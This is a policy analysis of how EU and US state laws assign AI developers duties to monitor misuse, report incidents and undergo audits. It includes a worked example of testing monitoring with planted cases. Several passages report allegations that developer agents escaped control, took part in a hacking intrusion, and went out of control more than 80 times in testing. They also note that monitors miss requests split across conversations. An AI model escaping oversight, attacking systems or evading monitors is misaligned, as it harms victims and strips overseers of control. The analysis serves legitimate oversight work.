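Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model becomes responsible for it if the change uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For a model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations, the limit is 2 × 10^25. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the limit for a model with systemic risk is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24, which is one-sixth of the limit in this example.

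Anyone who modifies an ordinary general-purpose model this heavily only has to document the changes. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* explains that anyone who does the same to a model with systemic risk takes on all the systemic-risk duties, including notifying the Commission. The law firm Slaughter and May says the original developer may also have to comply.

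Training out a model's refusals takes far less computing power than the one-third threshold. But the guidelines treat computing power as only an indicative test of whether a change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Removing the refusals from a model that can help design weapons could greatly increase the risk, so the Commission could argue that whoever removed them is responsible. However, its own FAQ says that modifiers become responsible only in "exceptional circumstances" and gives the one-third rule as the test. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

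The original developer probably remains responsible for lightly modified copies. Freshfields says the Commission treats a model as the same model throughout its life unless another company significantly modifies it. The position is less clear in New York, where a developer could argue that a retrained copy is no longer its model.

The state laws can also leave a heavily modified model with no responsible developer. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and publishes it, and a second company spends another 4 × 10^25 improving it. SB 53 counts both amounts, so the result is a frontier model. But a frontier developer is a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the frontier-model threshold, and neither company has done so alone. The law could be read to count the first company's training toward the second company's total, but then anyone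 who retrained a large enough model at home would also be a frontier developer. In the EU, the second company would have all the duties because it used 44% as much computing power as the original training.

### Privacy law

A developer that wants to monitor more closely must also comply with privacy law. In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation requires a legal basis for processing personal data, such as a legal obligation or a legitimate interest that outweighs the user's interests. Scanning conversations is hard to justify as a legal obligation, because the Code is voluntary and lets developers choose their methods. A developer is more likely to rely on its legitimate interest in preventing serious harm, and this basis is easier to defend when the search is narrow.

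The regulation also limits data collection to what is necessary and prohibits keeping data longer than necessary. This is in tension with the Code's warning that developers may lose information they later need to explain an incident.

The Code leaves these conflicts to other laws. Developers may redact incident reports where EU law requires it, and the five-year retention rule is "without prejudice" to that law. The Code also lists privacy among the risks developers must draw on when identifying systemic risks, so monitoring itself can create a risk they have to consider.

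The EU's ePrivacy Directive separately protects the confidentiality of communications. A developer that scans messages to its own chatbot can argue that it is the recipient and so isn't intercepting anything. The argument is weaker if the model is part of an email service and processes messages between two people.

In the United States, the Stored Communications Act restricts when companies that provide communication or data storage services to the public may disclose the content of users' communications. Congress passed the Act in 1986, and it is debatable whether chatbots count as either kind of service. Even if the Act applies, it would do little to stop a developer from scanning its own traffic, because it mainly limits disclosure.

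The Act also wouldn't obstruct most incident reports, because the four items California requires needn't include a user's words. Referring a user to the police is harder, since officers will want the conversation. The Act allows, but doesn't require, a company to disclose content to the government if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury requires disclosure "without delay". This exception plainly covers a user who says he will attack a school tomorrow. A cautious lawyer might decide that it doesn't cover one who seems likely to attack somebody within a year, which is roughly the problem the Tumbler Ridge account posed.

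The Act also allows disclosure with the user's consent, which a developer could seek in its terms of service. A court might not accept that clicking "I agree" amounts to consent to a police referral.

### Small and foreign developers

The European Commission can designate a model below the EU's computing threshold as a systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The developer of a model above the threshold can argue that the model doesn't belong in the systemic-risk class. California and New York have no procedure for designating models, so a model that was cheap to train but became as dangerous as the largest ones would stay outside their laws until legislators acted. The penalty clause in California's SB 53, like New York's, names only large developers, although smaller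 ones must report incidents too.

Foreign companies that place a model on the EU market have the same duties as European ones and must appoint a representative in the EU. Uploading a model to a public repository counts as placing it on the market. A foreign developer can avoid responsibility by clearly excluding use in the EU. If a Chinese developer excluded EU use, and a Canadian company built the model into a chatbot and sold the chatbot in Germany, the Canadian company would become responsible for the model.

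SB 53 may apply beyond California because it sets no territorial limit, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes. New York's RAISE Act does set one, but it may exclude little. Read literally, the words "operating in whole or in part" would cover a single downloaded copy running on a laptop in Buffalo, so the law would apply to that model's developer anywhere in the world.

| Setting | What the developer can see | What it owes in the EU | What it owes in California and New York |
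|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | Tips and public traces | All systemic-risk duties, with fewer workable methods | A transparency report at release, and reports of incidents it learns of |
| Cloud platform or another company's product | Whatever the contract provides | Monitoring of the model and incident reports | Reports of incidents it learns of; the other companies owe nothing |
| Zero data retention | Each request during processing, and perhaps a safety signal | "Appropriate" monitoring; incident reports may lack the inputs | Reports of incidents it learns of; no duty to keep prompts |
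| Copy modified by somebody else | Usually nothing | Probably the same duties as before; a heavy modifier has them too | Unclear for the original developer; the modifier rarely owes anything |
| Model below the computing threshold | Depends on how it offers the model | No systemic-risk duties unless the Commission designates the model | Nothing, though California encourages frontier developers to report |
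| Developer based abroad | Depends on how it offers the model | The same duties, plus a representative, if the model is on the EU market | The same duties in New York if the model operates there, and possibly in California |

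## Who enforces the duties, and what has been enforced

California's SB 53 requires even frontier developers with modest revenue to report critical safety incidents, but sets no penalty if they don't. The penalty clause, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, applies only to "a large frontier developer". Such a company can be penalized for failing to publish or send a required document, making a prohibited misleading statement, failing to report an incident, or failing to follow its own framework.

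The state might still be able to penalize a smaller developer under its Unfair Competition Law. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, that law covers "unlawful" business practices as well as unfair or fraudulent ones, and failing to file a report that SB 53 requires is arguably unlawful. The developer could argue that the legislature chose to leave small companies out of the penalty clause. The state would also be seeking only $2,500 per violation.

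### Powers and maximum fines

| | Who may act | Information they can demand | What they can order | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | The AI Office, on behalf of the European Commission | Documents and answers about compliance; access to the model for an evaluation | Steps to comply or reduce risk; restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
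| California | The Attorney General | The reports SB 53 requires, and more by subpoena | Nothing under SB 53's penalty clause; a court can order changes under other laws | $1 million per violation, for large developers |
| New York (from January 2027) | The Attorney General; DIGIT receives reports and makes rules | The reports the RAISE Act requires, and more by subpoena | Further reporting or publication, through DIGIT's rules | $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, for large developers |
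| Illinois (in stages from January 2027) | Probably the Attorney General | Probably much the same as in California | Probably little beyond penalties | Probably a few million dollars per violation at most |

The Illinois entries assume that the state's enforcement rules resemble those of California and New York, as its core requirements do.

The EU's percentage exceeds €15 million once a company's turnover passes €500 million, so it would set the maximum fine for most of the developers discussed here. A developer with €20 billion in turnover could be fined €600 million. SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation equals about 26 minutes of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion a year. The total could be much higher if a court counted many violations, but SB 53 doesn't specify how to count them.

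### The AI Office's first four months

The AI Office first used its powers over general-purpose models on 29 August 2026, within a month of gaining them. Mondaq describes two sets of requests for information. One asked developers about security, outside evaluations and how they monitor models on the market. The other went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published detailed summaries of their training data or joined informal talks about compliance.

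These requests are legally binding. Each must include its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline, and a warning that the Commission can fine a company for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92 of the AI Act. It can then require the developer to comply, to reduce a serious risk or, in extreme cases, to restrict the model or take it off the market. The Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules, refuses access for an evaluation or ignores a corrective measure.

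Before August, the Commission had to rely on developers to give it access voluntarily. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that OpenAI had offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, but that four or five meetings with Anthropic had produced no agreement on access to its Mythos model. The Commission can now insist on access, but it also needs secure environments for testing, and it was still working on its own in September, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

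On 6 November, the AI Office sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, asking how many incidents had occurred and which had happened in Europe. Virkkunen told ECO and other journalists that the companies had been filing incident reports, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. Without the total, the AI Office can't yet tell whether it has received every reportable incident.

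Virkkunen described requests for information as the usual first step and investigations as a possible next one. Euronews had reported in October that the Commission was investigating both companies, so the Commission seems to have been gathering information without opening formal proceedings. By early December, no formal model evaluation, corrective order or fine against the developer of a model with systemic risk appears to have become public.

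That is unsurprising after four months. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security that he expected corrective orders to outnumber large fines in the first year. He thought an order to stop using a system until its owner could prove compliance might hurt more than a fine.

### What California has done

California appears to have taken no public penalty action under SB 53, which has been in force since January 2026. The clearest public allegation of a breach is the Midas Project's complaint that OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex without promised safeguards. OpenAI says it complied with the law. California's justice department would not tell Fortune whether it was investigating.

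Attorney General Bonta has gone further over the Hugging Face intrusion, announcing a formal investigation in September and then serving OpenAI with a subpoena as part of a broader inquiry into its cybersecurity incidents. The California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) says developers are responsible for making sure their models don't "perpetrate or enable cyberattacks", during testing or deployment. "Enable" would also cover misuse by customers.

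Bonta's suit, filed on 16 November under older laws, seeks $2,500 per violation from each defendant rather than SB 53's $1 million, which fits Cal OES's view that the intrusion wasn't reportable. He also wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The older laws provide for these remedies, but SB 53's penalty clause doesn't.

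The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped. OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The company says it has published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with the office. No court has ruled on the allegations.

### Other lawsuits and the federal inquiry

On 12 November, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in San Francisco. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on the same law as Bonta's suit. The groups want to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). Only the Attorney General can recover SB 53's penalties. Under the Unfair Competition Law, private plaintiffs have to show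 that they lost money or property, which may be hard for groups that no agent has attacked.

Other states have had to use general laws because they have no frontier AI statute in force. PPC Land (2026) reports that Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June for deceptive trade practices, negligence and public nuisance, among other claims, and sought up to $10,000 per violation. Florida later asked for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from doing frontier work without outside oversight, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. By mid-November at least eight states were suing the company over harm to ChatGPT users and others. Some of these suits allege that the chatbot coached people to hurt or kill others, so they deal with misuse more directly than Bonta's does.

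New York and Illinois have no enforcement record because their acts haven't taken effect.

An official of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, confirmed an industry-wide inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers, according to Infobae's *OpenAI enfrenta una nueva citación judicial por los riesgos cibernéticos* (2026). The inquiry concerns possible dangers to consumers. Reuters called it the first formal US enforcement step on AI agents that exceed their limits, according to Observator News' *Investigaţie deschisă asupra OpenAI de procurorul general al Californiei*. The FTC doesn't enforce the state reporting laws, and it doesn't appear to have announced any charges or findings by early December.

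### Why a failure to monitor is hard to prove

Bonta could cite the attack on Hugging Face as evidence that OpenAI's monitoring had failed, because Hugging Face noticed it before OpenAI did. When a developer misses a customer's misuse, there may be no victim to notice it.

The developer also holds nearly all the records, and there can be too many for a regulator to search. By the end of September, OpenAI was reviewing about 50 petabytes of training and evaluation data for unauthorised activity by its agents. Infobae reports that the review used about 7,000 graphics processors, cost more than $500,000 a day and could take months. Four days of the review would cost about as much as California's justice department expected to spend in a year enforcing SB 53.

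Regulators have to ask the developer what happened. California Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. If a company's answer is inadequate, California has to ask a court to enforce the subpoena, whereas the European Commission can impose a fine itself. A developer's records may also be incomplete for innocent reasons, since SB 53 doesn't require developers to keep conversations.

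California keeps incident reports confidential, and the AI Office doesn't appear to publish a count. Outsiders therefore can't see whether a company has filed unusually few reports, which might be a reason to investigate it.

### One failure under two laws

Suppose a large developer with €10 billion in turnover has signed the EU Code and promised in its California framework that software will scan every conversation on its chatbot for biological weapons work. On 1 March 2027 the developer switches off the scanning for free accounts to save computing power, and on 12 April it resumes the scanning. Nobody is known to have been hurt.

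Under SB 53, the Attorney General would have to prove that:

- the company was a large frontier developer;
- the framework in force at the time contained the promise;
- the software didn't scan free accounts during those six weeks.

He wouldn't have to prove that anybody misused the model, or that the scanning was necessary. He might be able to prove most of the case with revenue figures and the published framework, and the rest with a configuration log or an employee's testimony. A court could treat the lapse as one violation, with a maximum penalty of $1 million, or as 42 daily violations, with a maximum of $42 million. But if the framework had promised only to "use automated monitoring", the company could point to its paid accounts and would probably win.

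The Attorney General would find it much harder to prove a failure to report. He would need to show that a critical safety incident had occurred and that the developer had discovered it more than 15 days earlier. With the scanning off, the developer might truthfully say it had discovered nothing.

The AI Office wouldn't need a promise, but because the Code is voluntary, it would have to prove a breach of Article 55 of the Act, using the Code as a guide to what the article requires. The main question would be whether monitoring was still "appropriate" while nobody scanned the free accounts. The developer could reply that it was scanning paid accounts, searching hacker forums and running a bug bounty, all of which fit the Code's list of methods.

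The AI Office could answer that free accounts may appeal to attackers because they don't require a payment card. If other developers' replies to the August requests show that they scan free accounts, the company would have to explain why it was different. Its own Model Report could be the best evidence, because a developer that told the AI Office its model was safe partly because of scanning would struggle to argue that the scanning was unnecessary. The records of key decisions that the Code requires might also show who approved the change and whether anyone assessed the risk.

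The AI Office would also have to show intent or negligence, which shouldn't be difficult when managers switched off a safeguard to save money. The maximum fine would be €300 million, and the developer could challenge it before the EU's Court of Justice.

The Commission could fine a developer for giving the AI Office a false answer, without having to argue about whether the developer's monitoring was "appropriate". For example, the AI Office might ask in May whether the monitoring software had scanned every conversation since January, and the developer might falsely say yes. The AI Office would still need to know enough to ask the question, and in this example it would most likely learn that from an employee using its anonymous whistleblower tool.

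### Federal attempts to override the state laws

The federal government has tried to stop states from regulating AI, but no federal statute overrides the states' frontier laws. On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which told the Attorney General to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. The order also denied some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws. Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group EPIC, argues that a president can't eliminate state laws by order (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

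The White House then asked Congress to act. Its March 2026 framework proposed that states should not regulate AI development or penalise developers for a third party's unlawful conduct, according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026). The proposal on third parties matters most for misuse, and would threaten a law that made OpenAI pay for a customer's crime. A reporting duty is different because the state penalises the developer for its own failure to report, though developers would probably dispute that distinction.

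In July the FTC voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement that federal rules can override a state law such as Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict. EPIC replied that the agency has no authority to override state law. The Justice Department and xAI had also challenged Colorado's act in court, but the state replaced it with a weaker law in May, before any court ruled. The litigation may have influenced that decision. As of early December, the Justice Department doesn't appear to have sued over the California, New York or Illinois frontier AI laws.

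### Federal bills that would require reports

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have required large developers to report critical safety incidents to federal and state regulators by the same deadlines as SB 53, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Its definition of catastrophic risk was also close to California's, so it would not have covered most misuse. Its penalties were tougher, at up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

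The draft would have barred state laws on AI development for three years but let states regulate deployment and use, which might include a duty to monitor customers after release. But the sponsors also planned to "federalize" the frontier laws of all three states, which critics said was hard to distinguish from abolishing them.

The narrower FRONTIER Act, which the same two representatives introduced in July, covers risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. Its original text bars only "new" state obligations, so SB 53 might survive in its current form, but California's plans for a 48-hour deadline and wider reporting would not. The bill does not affect generally applicable law, so Bonta's suit under the Unfair Competition Law could probably continue.

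Trahan's planned rewrite would let state laws stand if they are more protective than the federal law, but someone would have to decide which ones qualify. Suppose the federal law required reports of near misses within 15 days, and New York required reports within 72 hours but only after mass casualties or huge losses. New York's law would have a stricter deadline but a narrower scope, so a court might have to compare the two laws provision by provision.

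Congress has failed to override state AI laws before. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill, and a later attempt to attach a similar measure to a defence bill also failed. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, which improves the prospects of Trahan's version. But Trump could veto it, and Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats, short of the 60 normally needed to end debate on a bill.

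States are still preparing their own laws. At a panel on 1 December, Utah legislator Doug Fiefia said he would bring back a bill requiring AI companies to publish safety protocols and report incidents (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He objected to a three-year federal ban because "three years is a lifetime in AI". If Congress first passed the FRONTIER Act in its original form, Utah's reporting duty would probably count as a new obligation, which the state couldn't impose.

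## Audits and other outside checks on monitoring

It is hard to prove that a developer monitored too little, partly because the developer holds nearly all the records. Illinois will be the first US state to make the largest developers show some of those records to an outsider every year. The requirement comes from the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026.

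Incident reporting becomes mandatory on 1 January 2027, when the Act takes effect, a year before the audits do. Frontier developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General. The period starts when the developer learns facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. Unlike New York's law, the Act doesn't mention the developer's own determination, so a company can't argue that it may wait for a committee to decide.

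The Act has the same 24-hour rule for imminent risks and the same four kinds of incident as California's SB 53, so it also excludes most misuse. It contains no duty to monitor users.

### What the Illinois auditor must examine

A large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The auditor reports on whether the developer has "substantially complied" with section 10 of the Act, explains any material deviations and recommends improvements. The report must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether senior staff have the authority to make the rules work.

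The Act limits the audit to section 10, although Latham & Watkins describe it as covering the whole Act. Section 10 contains the duties to publish and follow a safety framework, to publish transparency reports and not to mislead the public. Incident reporting is in section 15, so the auditor needn't check whether the developer met the 72-hour deadline. The auditor can still examine how the developer identifies and responds to incidents, because the framework must describe this. Oddly, Illinois will accept a federal law in place of its own only if that law requires audits of incident reporting.

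Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the audit's result. But the developer chooses the auditor, and the Act doesn't limit how many years the same firm can serve, so an auditor that hopes to be rehired has a reason to be lenient.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the agency and the Attorney General. Under the Act, officials get a redacted version even when they ask for the report, although National Law Review's summary of the Act states that the full report goes to the state. Only the developer has to keep the full text. But the Act exempts any unredacted copy the state holds from public records requests, so legislators evidently expected officials to obtain one sometimes, perhaps by subpoena.

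### Would the audit test whether monitoring works?

Suppose a developer commits in its framework to using "classifiers and trained reviewers to identify weapons misuse". An auditor who sees the classifier running, reads the reviewers' manual and interviews six reviewers would find that the developer has complied. Even if the classifier missed most weapons requests, that wouldn't count as a deviation, because the framework sets no detection rate.

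If the company had promised in its framework that a reviewer would read every flagged conversation within a day, the auditor would have to check how quickly each one was read. The word "substantially" would still allow some delays. An auditor would probably pass a company whose reviewers read 97% of flagged conversations within a day and the rest within a week, although one of the late ones might be about a nerve agent.

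Audits could arguably be expected to do more. The Act requires them to follow generally accepted auditing standards, and auditors in other fields often test whether a control worked over a period as well as whether it was sensibly designed. Latham & Watkins suggests that firms with experience of SOC 2, a common type of security audit, could learn to audit frontier developers, and one version of SOC 2 includes both tests. An auditor who followed that practice would sample flagged conversations and check what happened to each.

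That would show whether reviewers did their work, but not how much misuse the classifier missed. So unless a framework sets a target for detection, the Illinois audit will mostly establish that a procedure exists and that staff follow it.

### California's two laws on auditors

Governor Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. Neither makes a developer undergo an audit:

| | Illinois's SB 315 | California's SB 813 | California's AB 1405 |
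|---|---|---|---|
| What it requires | Large frontier developers must hire an auditor every year | The state must set criteria for approving "independent verification organizations" | Auditors must register and follow rules on independence |
| Main date | 1 January 2028 | 1 January 2028 | 1 January 2029 |
| Who receives the findings | The public and the state, with redactions | No rule on findings, but approved organisations report their methods to the state | The company that the auditor examined |

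*Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, calls the SB 813 framework voluntary. According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier version of the bill would have created a state commission and an advanced safety standard for systems that substantially exceed the minimum requirements. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), contains neither.

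The law could still help California learn how to measure monitoring before the state requires anyone to be measured. An organisation that wants the state's approval must submit the metrics and methods it proposes to use, and the state must consider how well the organisation can assess a model "in operation". The recommendations that Newsom published in November include independent verification during deployment, which could become a requirement.

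SB 813 also makes an audit relevant, though not conclusive, in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system. A developer that expects victims of misuse to sue might therefore buy an audit, but its lawyers might advise against one because a bad result could help the victims' case.

AB 1405 has stricter rules on auditor independence than Illinois does. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors can't examine their own work. They also can't assign anyone to an audit who, in the previous 12 months, held a job at the developer with material responsibility for its subject. The report must describe any material gaps in the auditor's access, so if the developer withheld its conversation logs, the auditor would have to report that.

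It is unclear whether these rules would apply to an audit done in San Francisco under Illinois law, since the "state law" in AB 1405 probably means California's. If they did apply, the auditor would have to keep the evidence for its findings for ten years, but Illinois lets the developer forbid the auditor to copy or keep anything.

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that safety audits work best when auditors have defined expectations to check against. Neither California law sets such expectations for misuse monitoring. OpenAI called the laws a step in the right direction but said it would prefer a federal requirement for independent technical assessments.

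### The White House accord and embedded evaluators

Developers have also accepted some outside checks that no law requires. The voluntary White House accord of 29 September 2026 provides for an external auditor. That month, Anthropic and OpenAI also pledged to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company instead of visiting once a year.

If managers decide to halve the review team, an embedded evaluator might find out that day, while an annual auditor would find out months later, if at all. But much depends on where the company puts the evaluator, since someone who sits with the team that tests unreleased models will learn little about what customers are doing. The terms also matter, especially whether the evaluator can publish without the company's approval and who can end the arrangement.

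The inquiry into the Hugging Face intrusion shows how a developer can shape a voluntary check. OpenAI limited the dates and subjects that METR and Redwood Research could examine. METR also used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models, according to the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney's *California is deciding who may verify AI*. The model METR used came from the same family as those that took part in the attack, so it might have overlooked the same things. Without free access on that scale, an investigator would need a large budget or a slower method.

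California could enforce these pledges only indirectly, through SB 53's ban on misleading the public about catastrophic risk. A developer could breach that ban by announcing that outsiders were checking its safeguards against weapons misuse after it had ended their work. Ending the work would probably not be a breach in itself.

### Employees who report ignored misuse

The staff who read flagged conversations may know that managers are ignoring misuse long before an auditor does. Illinois protects "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, when they report concerns to the state agency, the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain colleagues. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has violated the Act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic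 risk.

Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to each person who uses it, and share the reports with directors every quarter. SB 53 added similar protections to California's Labor Code.

Whether ignored misuse qualifies depends on its scale and on what the developer has promised. Consider three reviewers whose managers won't act:

- The first has found a user who is close to making a nerve agent. She can report a danger from a catastrophic risk.
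- The second works for a company whose framework promises to review flagged conversations within a day, and they are waiting three weeks. He can report a violation even if nobody is in danger.
- The third has read an account like the Tumbler Ridge attacker's. A school shooting falls outside the definition of catastrophic risk, and the framework probably doesn't cover it, so she has neither ground. She may not be a covered employee at all.

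Illinois's older Whistleblower Act may help the third reviewer. It protects employees who, in good faith, tell a government or law enforcement agency about an employer's practice that poses a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, and it has no casualty threshold. The reviewer could argue that leaving credible threats unreported is such a practice, although the company would answer that the danger comes from the user. SB 315 also amends the older law to protect any employee who reports a violation of the new Act in good faith, so employees don't always need a covered role to be protected.

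Both Illinois laws protect employees, so they may not cover reviewers who work for a contractor. AB 1405 protects an auditor's own staff if they report that the auditor broke its rules, but not if the auditor did its job properly and they report that the developer was ignoring misuse.

### What a real test of monitoring would involve

Planted requests could expose a developer that barely monitors, and they can also measure how much misuse a better system misses. In a hypothetical example, an auditor opens 100 ordinary accounts over three months and uses each for one case of fake misuse, such as asking for help to break into a water company. One senior person at the developer holds a sealed list of the accounts so that the auditor isn't reported to the police. The monitoring staff, who don't know about the test, and their software detect 70 of the 100 cases.

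The measured detection rate is 70%, but a different sample of 100 cases would have given a slightly different figure. The standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 100), or about 0.046. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of about 9 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 61% to 79%. With 1,000 cases and the same rate, the margin would shrink to about 3 points. A rival that detected 80 cases out of 100 wouldn't be clearly better, because the 10-point difference between the two companies is within its margin of about 12 points.

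The interval accounts for chance but not for differences between the planted cases and real misuse. Suppose the developer detected 45 of the 50 cases that were plain requests, but only 25 of the 50 in which the request was split across several conversations. A hacker who splits his requests would then have about an even chance of escaping detection, whatever the overall detection rate. The auditor should report the detection rate for each method separately and keep inventing new methods, since the developer will train its classifiers on the old ones.

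The test should continue after the software raises a flag. If reviewers wrongly dismiss 14 of the 70 detected cases, the developer acts on only 56 of the original 100. The auditor should also measure how long each case waits to be reviewed and then decided. If reviewers read 90% of flagged conversations within an hour and leave the rest for three weeks, the median wait is still under an hour, so the auditor needs to publish the longest waits and count the conversations that nobody has opened.

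Planted cases don't show what real users are doing, so the auditor also needs a sample of the logs. A random sample is a poor way to find rare misuse. If one conversation in 100,000 is malicious, a random sample of 10,000 has about a 90% chance of containing none. It makes more sense to sample conversations that the classifier scored just below the threshold for a flag, along with earlier conversations of users the developer later banned. A random sample is still good for checking whether the software scanned everything the developer claims it did.

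Outside checks on monitoring depend on records. If a developer deletes conversations after 30 days, an auditor who comes once a year can examine only about a twelfth of the year's traffic. Developers should therefore keep flagged conversations, and the decisions about them, at least until the next audit. To test this, the auditor could pick 50 of the year's bans at random and count how many the developer can still explain. The AI Kill Switch Act, a July 2026 bill in Congress, would require developers to preserve forensic records, according to National Law Review.

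The Illinois Act gives auditors access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for their work. Those materials could include logs, but only if the audit has to test detection. An auditor would need permission to plant test cases of misuse, because doing so would deliberately break the developer's usage rules. The EU Code protects outside evaluators from retaliation but doesn't give them the user records that the rest of the test requires.

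### Privacy, secrecy and too few auditors

Privacy is the most serious objection to letting auditors read logs. It hardly applies to planted cases, which involve only the auditor's own conversations, and that is a good reason to start with them. For real conversations, Illinois lets developers require auditors to work on the premises and take no copies. Removing names does not fully protect users, since someone who mentions a rare illness and a small town may still be recognisable. The auditor could instead run its own software on the developer's servers, take away only the totals, and read a conversation only when the software finds strong signs of misuse.

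Developers will also object that publishing audit results helps attackers. If criminals read that a company detects only half of split requests, they will know to split theirs. This is a fair reason to delay publishing the details until the company has fixed the weakness, though the public could still see the overall rate in the meantime. But it hardly justifies keeping the details from the Attorney General. Illinois could require developers to send the state the full audit report, which the Act already shields from public records requests.

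Qualified auditors will be scarce at first. Latham & Watkins point out that financial auditors may not understand AI safety, while safety researchers may lack audit experience or the independence the Act requires. Singer and colleagues conclude that California needs a stronger evaluation system. The obvious remedy is to form teams that include both auditors and safety researchers. Only a handful of developers are large enough to need an audit, so a few teams could cover them all.

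An audit firm with only six possible clients has a strong reason not to offend any of them, even if its fee never depends on the result. A state could avoid this problem by assigning the auditors and paying them itself. Illinois already charges large frontier developers a share of the cost of running the Act, and its legislature could add the auditors' fees to that charge.
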